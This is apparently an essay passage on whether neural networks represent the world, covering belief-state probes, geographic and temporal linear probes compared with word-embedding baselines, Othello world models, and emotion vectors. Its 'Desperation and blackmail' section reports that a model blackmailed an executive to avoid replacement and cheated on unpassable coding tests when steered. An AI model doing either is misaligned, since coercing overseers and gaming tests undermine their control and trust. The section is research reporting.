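One example is a source of 0s and 1s with two hidden states, A and B. From A, it either emits a 0 and stays in A, or emits a 1 and moves to B, each with probability one half. From B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A. A typical output is 0110011110. The 1s always come in runs of even length, because the source can emit a 0 only from A, and it takes two 1s to leave A and come back.

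After a 0, the source is in A, so the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After an odd number of 1s since the last 0, it is in B, and the next symbol is certain to be 1. After an even number, it is back in A. A perfect predictor therefore has to track whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. The last few symbols are not always enough to determine this. If a predictor uses only the last three symbols and they are all 1s, its best estimate of the probability of another 1 is 75 per cent, while the correct figure is either 50 or 100 per cent, depending on the earlier symbols.

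A predictive state is the class of all histories that lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows. Once this source has emitted a 0, there are two predictive states, which correspond to A and B. A perfect predictor that reads one symbol at a time and stores information about the past only in its internal state must distinguish them. If its internal state were the same after an odd and an even number of 1s, it would make the same prediction in both cases and be wrong in at least one.

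This argument proves more than most of the theorems about control do. The predictor's internal state carries information about the source's hidden state and determines the prediction. The internal state also changes as the hidden state does, since each 1 switches both between odd and even and a 0 leaves both at even. So for this kind of predictor, perfect prediction requires information, structural correspondence and use.

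The requirement of perfect prediction matters. The lowest possible average loss for this source is 0.667 bits per symbol. A table that predicts from the last ten symbols needs at most 1,024 entries and has an average loss of 0.675 bits. It predicts less well than the optimum only when all ten symbols are 1s, which happens one time in 32. Training that stopped within 2 per cent of the optimum could therefore stop at the table, which cannot keep track of a long run of 1s. Representationalists can answer that a two-state predictor is much smaller than the table and more accurate, so limited memory would favour it.

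Even a perfect predictor cannot discover what A and B are. A clerk who repeatedly tosses a coin, writing 0 for heads and 11 for tails, produces sequences with exactly the same probabilities, as does a clerk who uses two fair coins in turn. A machine with a ball rolling between two trays could do the same. All these mechanisms have the same predictive states, and no amount of output would distinguish them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, note that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same process.

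The same holds for differences between histories. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) states mathematically that two contexts cannot affect the future differently if they have the same predictive vector, a list of numbers that determines all predictions. A perfect predictor therefore gains nothing by distinguishing them, even if they describe quite different situations. Some trained networks go further and merge states even when all they share is the set of legal next moves.

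### Belief states in transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers trained only to predict the next token contain the belief states that the theory describes. A belief state gives the probability of each of a source's hidden states, given the tokens so far. It changes with each new token by a fixed rule. The rule multiplies each hidden state's current probability by the probability that this state emits the observed token and moves to a particular next state. It then adds up the products for each next state and rescales the totals to sum to 1.

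For the source of even runs, the initial probabilities are two-thirds for A and one-third for B, because the source spends two-thirds of its time in A. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. The probability that the source was in A and emitted a 1 is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and in that case it is now in B. The probability that it was in B and emitted a 1 is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, and in that case it is now in A. After rescaling, A and B each have a probability of one half. A second 1 returns the probabilities to two-thirds and one-third, and the first 0 makes A certain.

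In their first experiment, Shai and colleagues used a source with three hidden states and three tokens. An observer can never be sure which state the source is in. The observer's possible belief states, each a set of probabilities for the three hidden states, form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers trained a transformer on the source's output and then fitted a linear probe from 64 activations to the three probabilities. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and a probe fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe's outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the probe had not imposed the pattern itself.

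The second experiment tested whether a network keeps information that helps predict later tokens but not the next one. For example, suppose a source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit, and someone starts reading at an unknown point. After either 01 or 10, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that is certain to be 0 if the reader saw 01, and is 0 only a quarter of the time if the reader saw 10.

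In their experiment, Shai and colleagues used a source that emits two random digits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. The source has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), but the R² for distances between next-token probabilities was only 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later tokens, although the relevant information was spread over several layers.

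The proof for the source of even runs does not guarantee this result, because it assumes a predictor that must carry everything it needs forward in its internal state. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it can work out again a distinction it has dropped. Shai and colleagues accept that the theory's implications for transformers are less clear, and they mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second source perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Their results are therefore evidence about what training tends to produce, and they support the moderate representationalist claim more than the strong one.

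The experiments were also small, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Board games and natural language would have more hidden states than a network has activations at each position, so the network could keep only a compressed version of their probabilities. Shai and colleagues did not test whether their networks use the belief states to update their predictions.

Later work supports the view that networks learn whatever representation is most compact for prediction, which need not resemble the mechanism behind the data. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and recurrent networks on the output of a source that a single quantum bit (qubit) can describe, but that no ordinary mechanism with a finite number of hidden states can generate. A linear probe recovered the qubit's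 state from both kinds of network. But an ordinary computer can calculate the same probabilities and produce the same tokens without containing a qubit, so finding a qubit's state in the network does not show that a qubit generated the data.

Networks that predict equally well can also differ in their internal representations. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports on transformers and recurrent networks trained on random walks across a grid, under several sets of constraints. In the transformers, the first attention step represented the walker's situation in the same way under every set of constraints, and later layers turned that representation into predictions for each set. The recurrent networks reached the same optimal loss without forming this representation as a separate stage.

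## Whether probes find more than word statistics

Shai and colleagues chose the hidden states of their sources, so they could check what their probes found. Ordinary text has no known source of this kind, but researchers have used the same kind of probe on large language models and recovered the positions of cities, the dates of historical figures and whether a sentence describes pain. Some of them took this as a sign of a world model. A deflationist can reply that words for nearby places appear alongside similar words in text, so the probe may have found only which words occur together.

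Static word embeddings make this reply testable. They give each word a list of numbers based on which words occur near it in a large body of text, and the list is the same in every context. If a probe works as well on these lists as on a language model, its success with the language model is not evidence that the model represents more than word statistics.

### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

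To fit a linear probe for latitude, a researcher records a language model's activations at the last token of each of thousands of place names. In Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, each layer produces 4,096 numbers per token. The researcher sets aside, say, a fifth of the places for testing and uses the rest to find the weights W that minimise ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where A holds the activations and Y the true latitudes. The first term is the sum of squared differences between the true and predicted latitudes, as in fitting a line. The second penalises large weights, such as the −9 and 10 in the double descent example.

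Probes are usually scored on the places set aside by R², which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared distances from the average. For example, if four test towns are at latitudes 10, 20, 30 and 40 and the probe gives 15, 20, 25 and 40, the squared errors add up to 50. The squared distances from the average latitude, 25, add up to 500, so R² is 0.9. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for giving the average every time, and negative for anything worse than that.

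### Succeeding for the wrong reason

A probe's high score may come more from what the probe learns than from what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained new probes to predict the random tags. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them for each word.

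A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3 per cent of the real tags right and 92.8 per cent of the random ones. The larger probe was hardly better at the real task, but it could memorise almost any labelling, so its success is poor evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

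However, selectivity also depends on the activations being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. A probe can look up a word's tag only if it can identify the word from the activations, which is easier with some activations than with others. The same linear probe had a selectivity of 31.4 points on ELMo's second layer, where Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word's identity is harder to read.

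Another check is to probe a network with random weights. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe of the trained network predicted both the latitude and the longitude of Manhattan intersections it had not seen with an R² of 0.988. When the same kind of network had random weights, the R² was still 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. Random weights contain no information about Manhattan, so those scores must have come from the inputs alone.

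### A map in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from a language model. They collected three sets of place names, with 39,585 from around the world, 29,997 from the United States and 19,838 from New York City. For time, they used 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books, and 28,389 newspaper headlines. They ran each name or headline through Llama-2 models of three sizes and trained linear probes on every layer.

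For places around the world, the probes reached an R² of 0.88 with the smallest model and 0.91 with the largest, a 70-billion-parameter model. For years of death, the scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.84. Scores for places in New York were much lower, from 0.22 to 0.36, probably because text rarely mentions most of the city's schools and bridges. Neural-network probes did little better than linear ones, so the information was easy to extract. Scores rose through the first half of each model's layers and then levelled off.

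Gurnee and Tegmark saw that the geography might come from the probe rather than the network. A network could have one activation for each country, which is 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. A probe that puts a weight of 47 on the activation for France and 65 on the one for Norway would get roughly the right latitude for every place in those countries. The network would record only which country a place is in, and the probe would have learned where the countries are from its own training data.

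To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then applied them to that country. In the largest model, the probe put about 7 per cent of places closer to a given place's true location than it put the place itself. This rose to 16 per cent when the probe had seen no places in the same country, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents space, because the model could still have a hierarchy of regional labels that cut across borders. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century made almost no difference.

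They also found single neurons that tracked place or date. Fixing a date neuron's activation at different values changed the decade that Llama-2-7B predicted for a famous song, film and book. They concluded that the models learn more than "superficial statistics" and have basic ingredients of a world model, though not a model of how the world changes.

### The same probes on fixed word vectors

They did not run their probes on static word embeddings. Barenholtz (2026) has now done so in *World Properties without World Models*, using the same names, the same split into training and test items, and the same kind of probe. Each name's vector was the average of its words' vectors, so "Los Angeles" became the average of "Los" and "Angeles". Probes on three standard sets of embeddings gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death.

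The embeddings contain no coordinates, but many ordinary words are associated with places in one part of the world. In one set of embeddings, places farther east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and places farther west were closer to the names of American universities. Places farther south were closer to words such as "dengue" and "madagascar". A probe can estimate a place's location by adding up many such weak clues.

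Averaging cannot tell apart two people or towns with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, a set of embeddings that has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word. An article's vector reflects the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. The results below cover only places and people with an article vector.

| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
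|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

On year of death, the article vectors do about as well as Llama-2-7B. On places, they match Pythia's R², but their typical error is twice as large. Because R² is based on squared errors, a few very large errors can lower it a lot, and Pythia probably makes more of those. So the article vectors can match a language model's R² while locating most places much less precisely.

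### What knowing the country is worth

A predictor can reach an R² of 0.9 with little geographic detail. Barenholtz scored one that uses only the country each place is in and always predicts the average position of that country's places, so every American town gets the same coordinates. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the networks, because most of the variation in coordinates is between countries. For year of death, using only the century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00.

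The score therefore mostly measures how well a probe sorts places into countries. Word associations should be good at this, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for its true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, even though this erased all differences between places in the same country.

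Another result is more favourable to representationalists. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function of the country could predict, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe could no longer locate places on a world map, but within countries its predictions still correlated with true latitude at 0.55 and true longitude at 0.53. Also removing whatever GloVe vectors could predict lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 thus carries information about where places lie within their countries, most of which a linear function cannot recover from GloVe vectors. The original probe had made little use of this information because its score depended far more on getting the country right.

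The hardest test trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. The probes did worse than always guessing the average, whatever vectors or activations they used. For Llama-2-7B, the R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. If two directions in the activations were simply proportional to latitude and longitude, a probe trained on any four continents would find them and could predict locations on the fifth, so Llama-2 has no map of that kind.

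The failure on longitude does not rule out that Llama-2 represents places on a globe, because a linear probe would fail on a perfect globe too. Suppose a network gave each place three numbers, its position on a sphere. A linear probe trained on places spread evenly along the equator from 20 degrees west to 180 degrees east would put a place at 100 degrees west at 80 degrees east, on the opposite side of the planet, because no weighted sum of the three numbers follows longitude all the way round. When the Americas were left out of the probe's training, the median longitude error for Llama-2 was 152 degrees. Latitude depends only on height above the plane of the equator, so a probe on a globe would get it nearly right. A globe therefore cannot explain Llama-2's median latitude error of 34 degrees when Europe was left out.

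Time gave a slightly better result. With one of five historical periods left out, Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero.

### Pain and emotion

Researchers have also used probes to argue that language models represent inner states. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation of pain in 25 language models. They wrote 200 sentences ending in "I feel:", half about physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain and half about related things such as fear, anger or harmless bodily sensations. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for the non-pain sentences from the average for the pain sentences, then removed from it the main ways in which the non-pain sentences differ among themselves. A sentence's score is how far its activations lie along this direction.

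On sentences held back from the calculation, a pain sentence scored higher than a non-pain sentence 91 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. This measure is called AUC, and guessing gives 50 per cent. Barenholtz applied the same method to averaged word vectors and got 85 to 88 per cent. The word vectors also passed a test of whether they could separate pain from injury, giving low scores to sentences about injuries that don't hurt. They did badly at separating pain from intense positive experiences, succeeding only 66 to 71 per cent of the time.

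In a later version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues tested word vectors themselves and found much the same separation, 84 to 88 per cent. They reply that word vectors do not reproduce other properties of the pain direction. They had written 420 short conversations, including some in which a user insults or manipulates the model and others in which the user is suffering. In the language models, harm to the model scored 1.03 standard deviations above the user's suffering. In four sets of word vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

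Tagliabue and colleagues also changed the target of the harsh words while keeping most of the wording, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". Across three kinds of attack, scores fell from between 0.25 and 0.70 to between −0.15 and 0.19. Shared vocabulary cannot account for most of that drop. But the drop doesn't show that the direction represents the model's own pain, and they accept that it might track the pain of whoever is about to speak.

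Their interventions gave mixed results. When they added the direction to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter model and made it choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it chose the harmful one 94 per cent of the time. But removing the direction left replies to hostile messages essentially unchanged in 24 of the 25 models. They caution that this null result is hard to interpret because the replies showed no distress to begin with.

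Sofroniew and colleagues reported in 2026 that a story character's emotion can be read from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and that changing those activations alters the model's behaviour. Their stories never named the emotion, so that the probe could not rely on the word. They did not release the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same instructions. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for always choosing the most common one. Words other than the emotion's name can indicate it, as when a story about a desperate man mentions arrest, debt and divorce. Even a direction computed from the emotion's name alone was right 28 to 33 per cent of the time.

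Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack models of the world. The language models' advantage could come from a richer record of word associations or from something of a different kind, and these comparisons do not show which. The article vectors also had help. Each belongs to an article that someone has already identified, whereas a language model has to work out which Paris a name refers to, and the vectors were learned from Wikipedia, which also supplied the list of places. However, averaging ignores word order, so it probably understates what associations can do. The largest language model in the comparison was Llama-2-7B, which is small and old by current standards. Comparisons of this sort also have no bearing on interventions, such as those on networks that play Othello. A probe's accuracy, even on new items, therefore does not by itself distinguish a representation of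 the world from word associations.

### Why the months form a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation of how counting neighbouring words could produce something like a map in fixed word vectors. The explanation starts from an association score for each pair of words, approximately log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), where Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur near each other and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would by chance. Embedding methods set the vectors so that the product of two words' vectors is close to their score.

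As a simplified example, suppose the score is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The dot products of the vectors (1, 0) for winter, (0, 1) for spring, (−1, 0) for summer and (0, −1) for autumn reproduce every score. For winter and summer, the dot product is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = −1. The four points lie on a circle in calendar order, although the method used only the scores.

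Real months are similar. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and hardly on which months they are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the score unchanged. They prove that under this symmetry the vectors consist of waves. Month number m gets the coordinates

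a₁ cos(30m°), a₁ sin(30m°), a₂ cos(60m°), a₂ sin(60m°), …

The first two coordinates put the twelve months on a circle, 30 degrees apart. The later coordinates complete two or more cycles a year, but they are smaller, so they add only ripples to the circle.

Years form an open curve because they do not wrap around. The curve's slowest wave changes steadily from the earliest year to the latest, so a linear probe can read an approximate date from it and use the faster waves to correct the estimate. The theory predicts that halving the squared error takes about twice as many coordinates for dates and four times as many for positions on a map, which have two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model. Their theory therefore explains how the results of Gurnee and Tegmark could arise from word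 counts.

The months still form a circle when Karkada and colleagues delete every count of two months occurring together, which removes 144 of the 625 million entries in a table for 25,000 words. The months stay in order because "ski" occurs more often with December and "beach" with August, and a handful of such seasonal words is enough to reconstruct the calendar. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" do not help. To explain this, Karkada and colleagues assume that a hidden variable, the time of year, makes each word more or less likely. If every seasonal word has its own peak in the year, the symmetry follows and need not be assumed.

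The theory is limited because a fixed vector cannot change with context. "May" is also a verb, so its fixed vector mixes both uses. In a language model, when the preceding text makes clear that "May" is a month, the months' activations become more circular from layer to layer.

Networks can also form circles that these counts could not produce. In the complete table of sums on the 113-hour clock, every number occurs equally often with every other number and with every answer, so counts of pairs contain no information about which numbers are neighbours. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied arranged the numbers on circles anyway, so it must have learned the circles from how three numbers go together in a sum.

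### Learning that departs from the counts

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, tracked how a network's dependence on word counts changes during training. They used transcripts of conversations with young children, with notes on what was happening. Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so "book" in a note and "book" in speech started out no more alike than "book" and "horse".

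In the test, a note states that the child asked for a new book, the child says "I love this", and the model predicts the next word. Wu and colleagues measured how much more likely the spoken word "book" was after this note than after one mentioning a toy. They did this for 100 nouns, each in 10 contexts, and called the average advantage the grounding gain. They also counted how often each noun's note token and speech token appeared in the same stretch of training text, and calculated how well these counts predicted which nouns had the largest gains.

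In transformers, the counts predicted the gains increasingly well early in training. Later, the R² for the counts fell while the gains kept growing. The same happened, less strongly, when the researchers replaced the notes with photographs. Wu and colleagues conclude that the networks first use simple co-occurrence and later learn something richer.

But R² could also fall if the network learned each noun's link from repeated co-occurrence, because once it had learned all the links well, the gains might no longer depend on the counts. Similarly, someone who learns vocabulary from flashcards will at first know best the words they have seen most often. Once they know all the words well, the number of times they saw each card no longer predicts much, even though they learned everything from the cards.

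The comparison between types of network is more convincing. An LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a fixed set of numbers, learned from the same transcripts. Its gains followed the counts increasingly closely but stayed small. Because the data was the same, the transformers' advantage must come from how they process it. Wu and colleagues traced this advantage to attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Certain heads in the middle layers carried information from the word in the note to the point where the network predicts the spoken word. Switching them off late in training raised the average surprise at the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of other heads left it at 4.76. So these networks look up the relevant part of the current scene, which a fixed list of associations cannot do, although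 in the main experiment the scene is itself made of words.

### Statistics or the world?

Gurnee and Tegmark, like their critic, contrast word statistics with representations of the world, but the world shapes text, as critics of the octopus argument pointed out. If neighbouring towns occur together in text because they share roads, weather and football leagues, a network that learns those associations has learned something about the world. That information is still geographical if static vectors also contain it.

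There is good evidence that word statistics carry geographic information. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language encodes geographical information*, used word statistics from newspapers to estimate the positions of the 50 largest cities in the United States. The estimates correlated with the cities' true longitude and latitude, but they gave only relative positions. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that the resulting map could not distinguish north from south or east from west, so it could have been a mirror image of the real one.

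Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, showed that the co-occurrence of city names in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels predicts the cities' longitude and latitude on his map of Middle-earth. The cities are fictional, but Tolkien kept their geography consistent as he wrote. Word statistics therefore reflect whatever guided the writing, which may be the real world, a fiction or a common mistake. This weakens the reply a little, because geographical structure in a network's activations doesn't by itself show that the network has learned facts about real places.

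In the same study, participants who read Tolkien's texts and participants who memorised a map gave very similar estimates of where the cities of Middle-earth lie. Most people would say that the readers had formed a mental map from words alone. This also weakens the opposite view, that anything derived from word statistics cannot be a real map.

Static vectors are built from word statistics, but they also carry information about the world and correspond to its structure to some degree. By either of those standards, a state can reflect both word statistics and the world. But if meeting those standards were enough for representation, a file of word vectors that nobody ever opened would represent the world's geography, just as the hanging rock would represent the weather. A representationalist who wants to claim more for language models than for the file has to show that the network uses the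 information.

Word associations also diverge from geography in many cases. A probe that relies on British spellings as a sign of the east, for example, will tend to place Irish towns too far east. Such cases probably account for some of the gap between errors of 2,448 and 758 kilometres.

Barenholtz recommends tests that exploit such disagreements, for instance a story about a town called New Bergen in Patagonia. Averaging the words in the town's name will place it near Norway whatever the story says, while a language model can take the rest of the sentence into account. The tests with rewritten insults and the two meanings of "May" were roughly of this kind, and in both the activations changed with the meaning of the sentence, so fixed associations between words cannot fully explain the results. A deflationist can still say that the models have learned subtler statistics, which include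 word order and context. But "statistics" then covers everything a network could learn from text, including where the towns are, so calling a state statistical is no longer a reason to deny that it represents a place.

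## Whether networks use the information found in them

A network can contain information it does not use, just as a file of word vectors can contain geographical information that nobody uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a simple example. A network receives a number x, and its three neurons have the activations x, 0 and x. The output is 0 times the first activation, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which equals x. A probe can recover x perfectly from the first neuron, but that neuron has no effect on the output.

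Large networks can hold a lot of information that they don't use. One type of layer in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, computes 3,072 activations and then reduces them to 768 numbers for the rest of the network. This step discards at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, and whatever a probe finds in those dimensions has no effect on the model's output.

Intervening on a network's activations can show whether the network uses the information in them. In the three-neuron network, setting the first activation to 50 does not change the output, while setting the third to 50 makes the output 50. In language models, researchers often take the new values from a run on another input, a method called activation patching. For example, they run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", store the activations of one component, and insert them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the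 model now answers "Paris", the component helps it recall where landmarks are.

### A board learned from lists of moves

The best-known test of this kind uses the board game Othello, a domain researchers know exactly. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing which move filled a square isn't enough to tell who holds it.

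Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of moves, written with a different symbol, such as A4, for each of the 60 squares where a player can put a disc. The network had to predict the next symbol. The training data did not state that there was a board or that C4 is next to B4. In new games the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when all games starting with a particular one of them were left out of the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

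The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 per cent for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer, and on about 25 per cent with random weights. Hewitt and Liang showed that a more powerful probe can learn a lot by itself, but the same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, so the low error rate is mostly due to the network's training.

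To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. In each of 1,000 partial games, they picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different state there. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer because those layers otherwise tended to restore the original disc. They did not change the list of moves given to the network.

Suppose a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square. Black may play on the empty square, because that traps the white disc. If an edit turns the white disc black, there is nothing left to trap in that row, and the move becomes illegal unless it traps discs in another direction. The researchers took the network's N most likely moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The network averaged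 0.12 errors per position. Without the edit, its predictions fitted the original board and averaged 2.68 errors against the edited one.

A second set of 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach. The average was 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

These results are hard to explain if the network predicts moves straight from patterns in the move list and its internal board is a by-product. In that case, the predictions should not have changed, because the move list had not. The unreachable boards also rule out a stored answer for each whole position, since no training game contained those positions. A single edit should change between two and three entries in the set of legal moves, and the network got nearly all of them right, as a program that keeps a record of each square would.

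Li and colleagues measured how much editing each square changed the probability of a predicted move. For the network trained on random games, the influential squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. For the one trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense because experts choose moves for strategic reasons.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the form was linear. In their tests, linear probes reached only 75 per cent accuracy when classifying squares as black, white or empty, but 99.6 per cent when classifying discs as the current player's or the opponent's.

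A small calculation shows why this made such a difference. Suppose one activation is +1 for a disc of the current player and −1 for an opponent's disc, and another is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when the product of the two is +1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum can compute that product, so a linear probe for colour can identify empty squares but do little better than chance on the rest. About 53 per cent of squares are empty, so such a probe would be right roughly three-quarters of the time, which is close to the accuracy of the linear probes.

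The new variables made editing simpler too. Li and colleagues had adjusted the activations in many small steps, but Nanda and colleagues added a fixed direction to the activations at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way gave 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 with no edit. Removing a disc gave 0.02, against 2.73 with no edit. Some of the network's attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits a network that sorts discs into mine and yours.

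They also found that the activations recorded which discs the latest move had turned over, although this information isn't needed to describe a position. Editing that record changed the predicted moves as well, though less cleanly, with 0.49 errors against 1.69.

The first linear probes therefore failed to find one particular variable, which is poor evidence that the network lacked a simple record of the board. Nanda and colleagues warn researchers against projecting their preconceptions onto networks. They imagine a physics model with a neuron that tracks the squared distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this a nonlinear representation, but Newton's law of gravity uses the squared distance, so that may be the more natural variable for the model.

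In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama-2 and Mistral, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy. This is evidence that the models contain the layout, but the evidence that networks use it still comes from the editing experiments.

### Desperation and blackmail

Edits to a large language model are harder to score because there is usually no list of correct outputs. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic nevertheless tried such edits with emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then computed a direction, or vector, for each emotion from the model's activations on these stories. According to Barenholtz, the method was much the same as for the pain direction. Static embeddings can also classify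 such stories, so the more important evidence comes from steering, which means adding the vector to the activations or subtracting it.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a test of what the vectors track. In the prompt, a user mentions taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. Only the number in the prompt changed, so a count of frightening words cannot explain the difference.

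In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time, though the released model rarely does so. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that strengthening the model's representation of "desperate" while suppressing that of "calm" raised the early version's rate to 72 per cent, and that steering the other way reduced it to zero.

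Steering also changed other behaviour. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, steering the model towards "desperate" made it cheat more often, and steering it towards "calm" made it cheat less. When the model chose between activities, steering it towards a pleasant emotion while it read one option made it more likely to choose that option.

The "desperate" vector sometimes increased cheating even when the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Desperate-sounding text therefore cannot fully explain the vector's effect on cheating.

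The evidence is still less precise than in Othello, where the rules fix the correct moves before anyone edits the board. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, while strong steering led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. A furious person might do that, but a steady rise in blackmail would have seemed to fit anger just as well. Because many different results can be interpreted as anger, no single result is a strong test of what the vector represents.

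Anthropic adds that none of this shows whether the model feels anything. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters to the current passage, not Claude's own mood over time. When Claude writes a story, that emotion may be a character's.

Goldenberg and Gross think even Anthropic's term "functional emotions" goes too far, because fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, whereas the vectors only change what the model is likely to write. They prefer to call the vectors abstract semantic representations of emotion concepts. Their objection is to crediting Claude with emotions, but Claude could use a representation of desperation without being desperate, as a novelist can when working out a plot. They still accept that the vectors represent emotion concepts and affect what Claude writes, which is all the representationalist needs.

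### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science for three criteria that a network's activations should meet if they represent a property of its inputs:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

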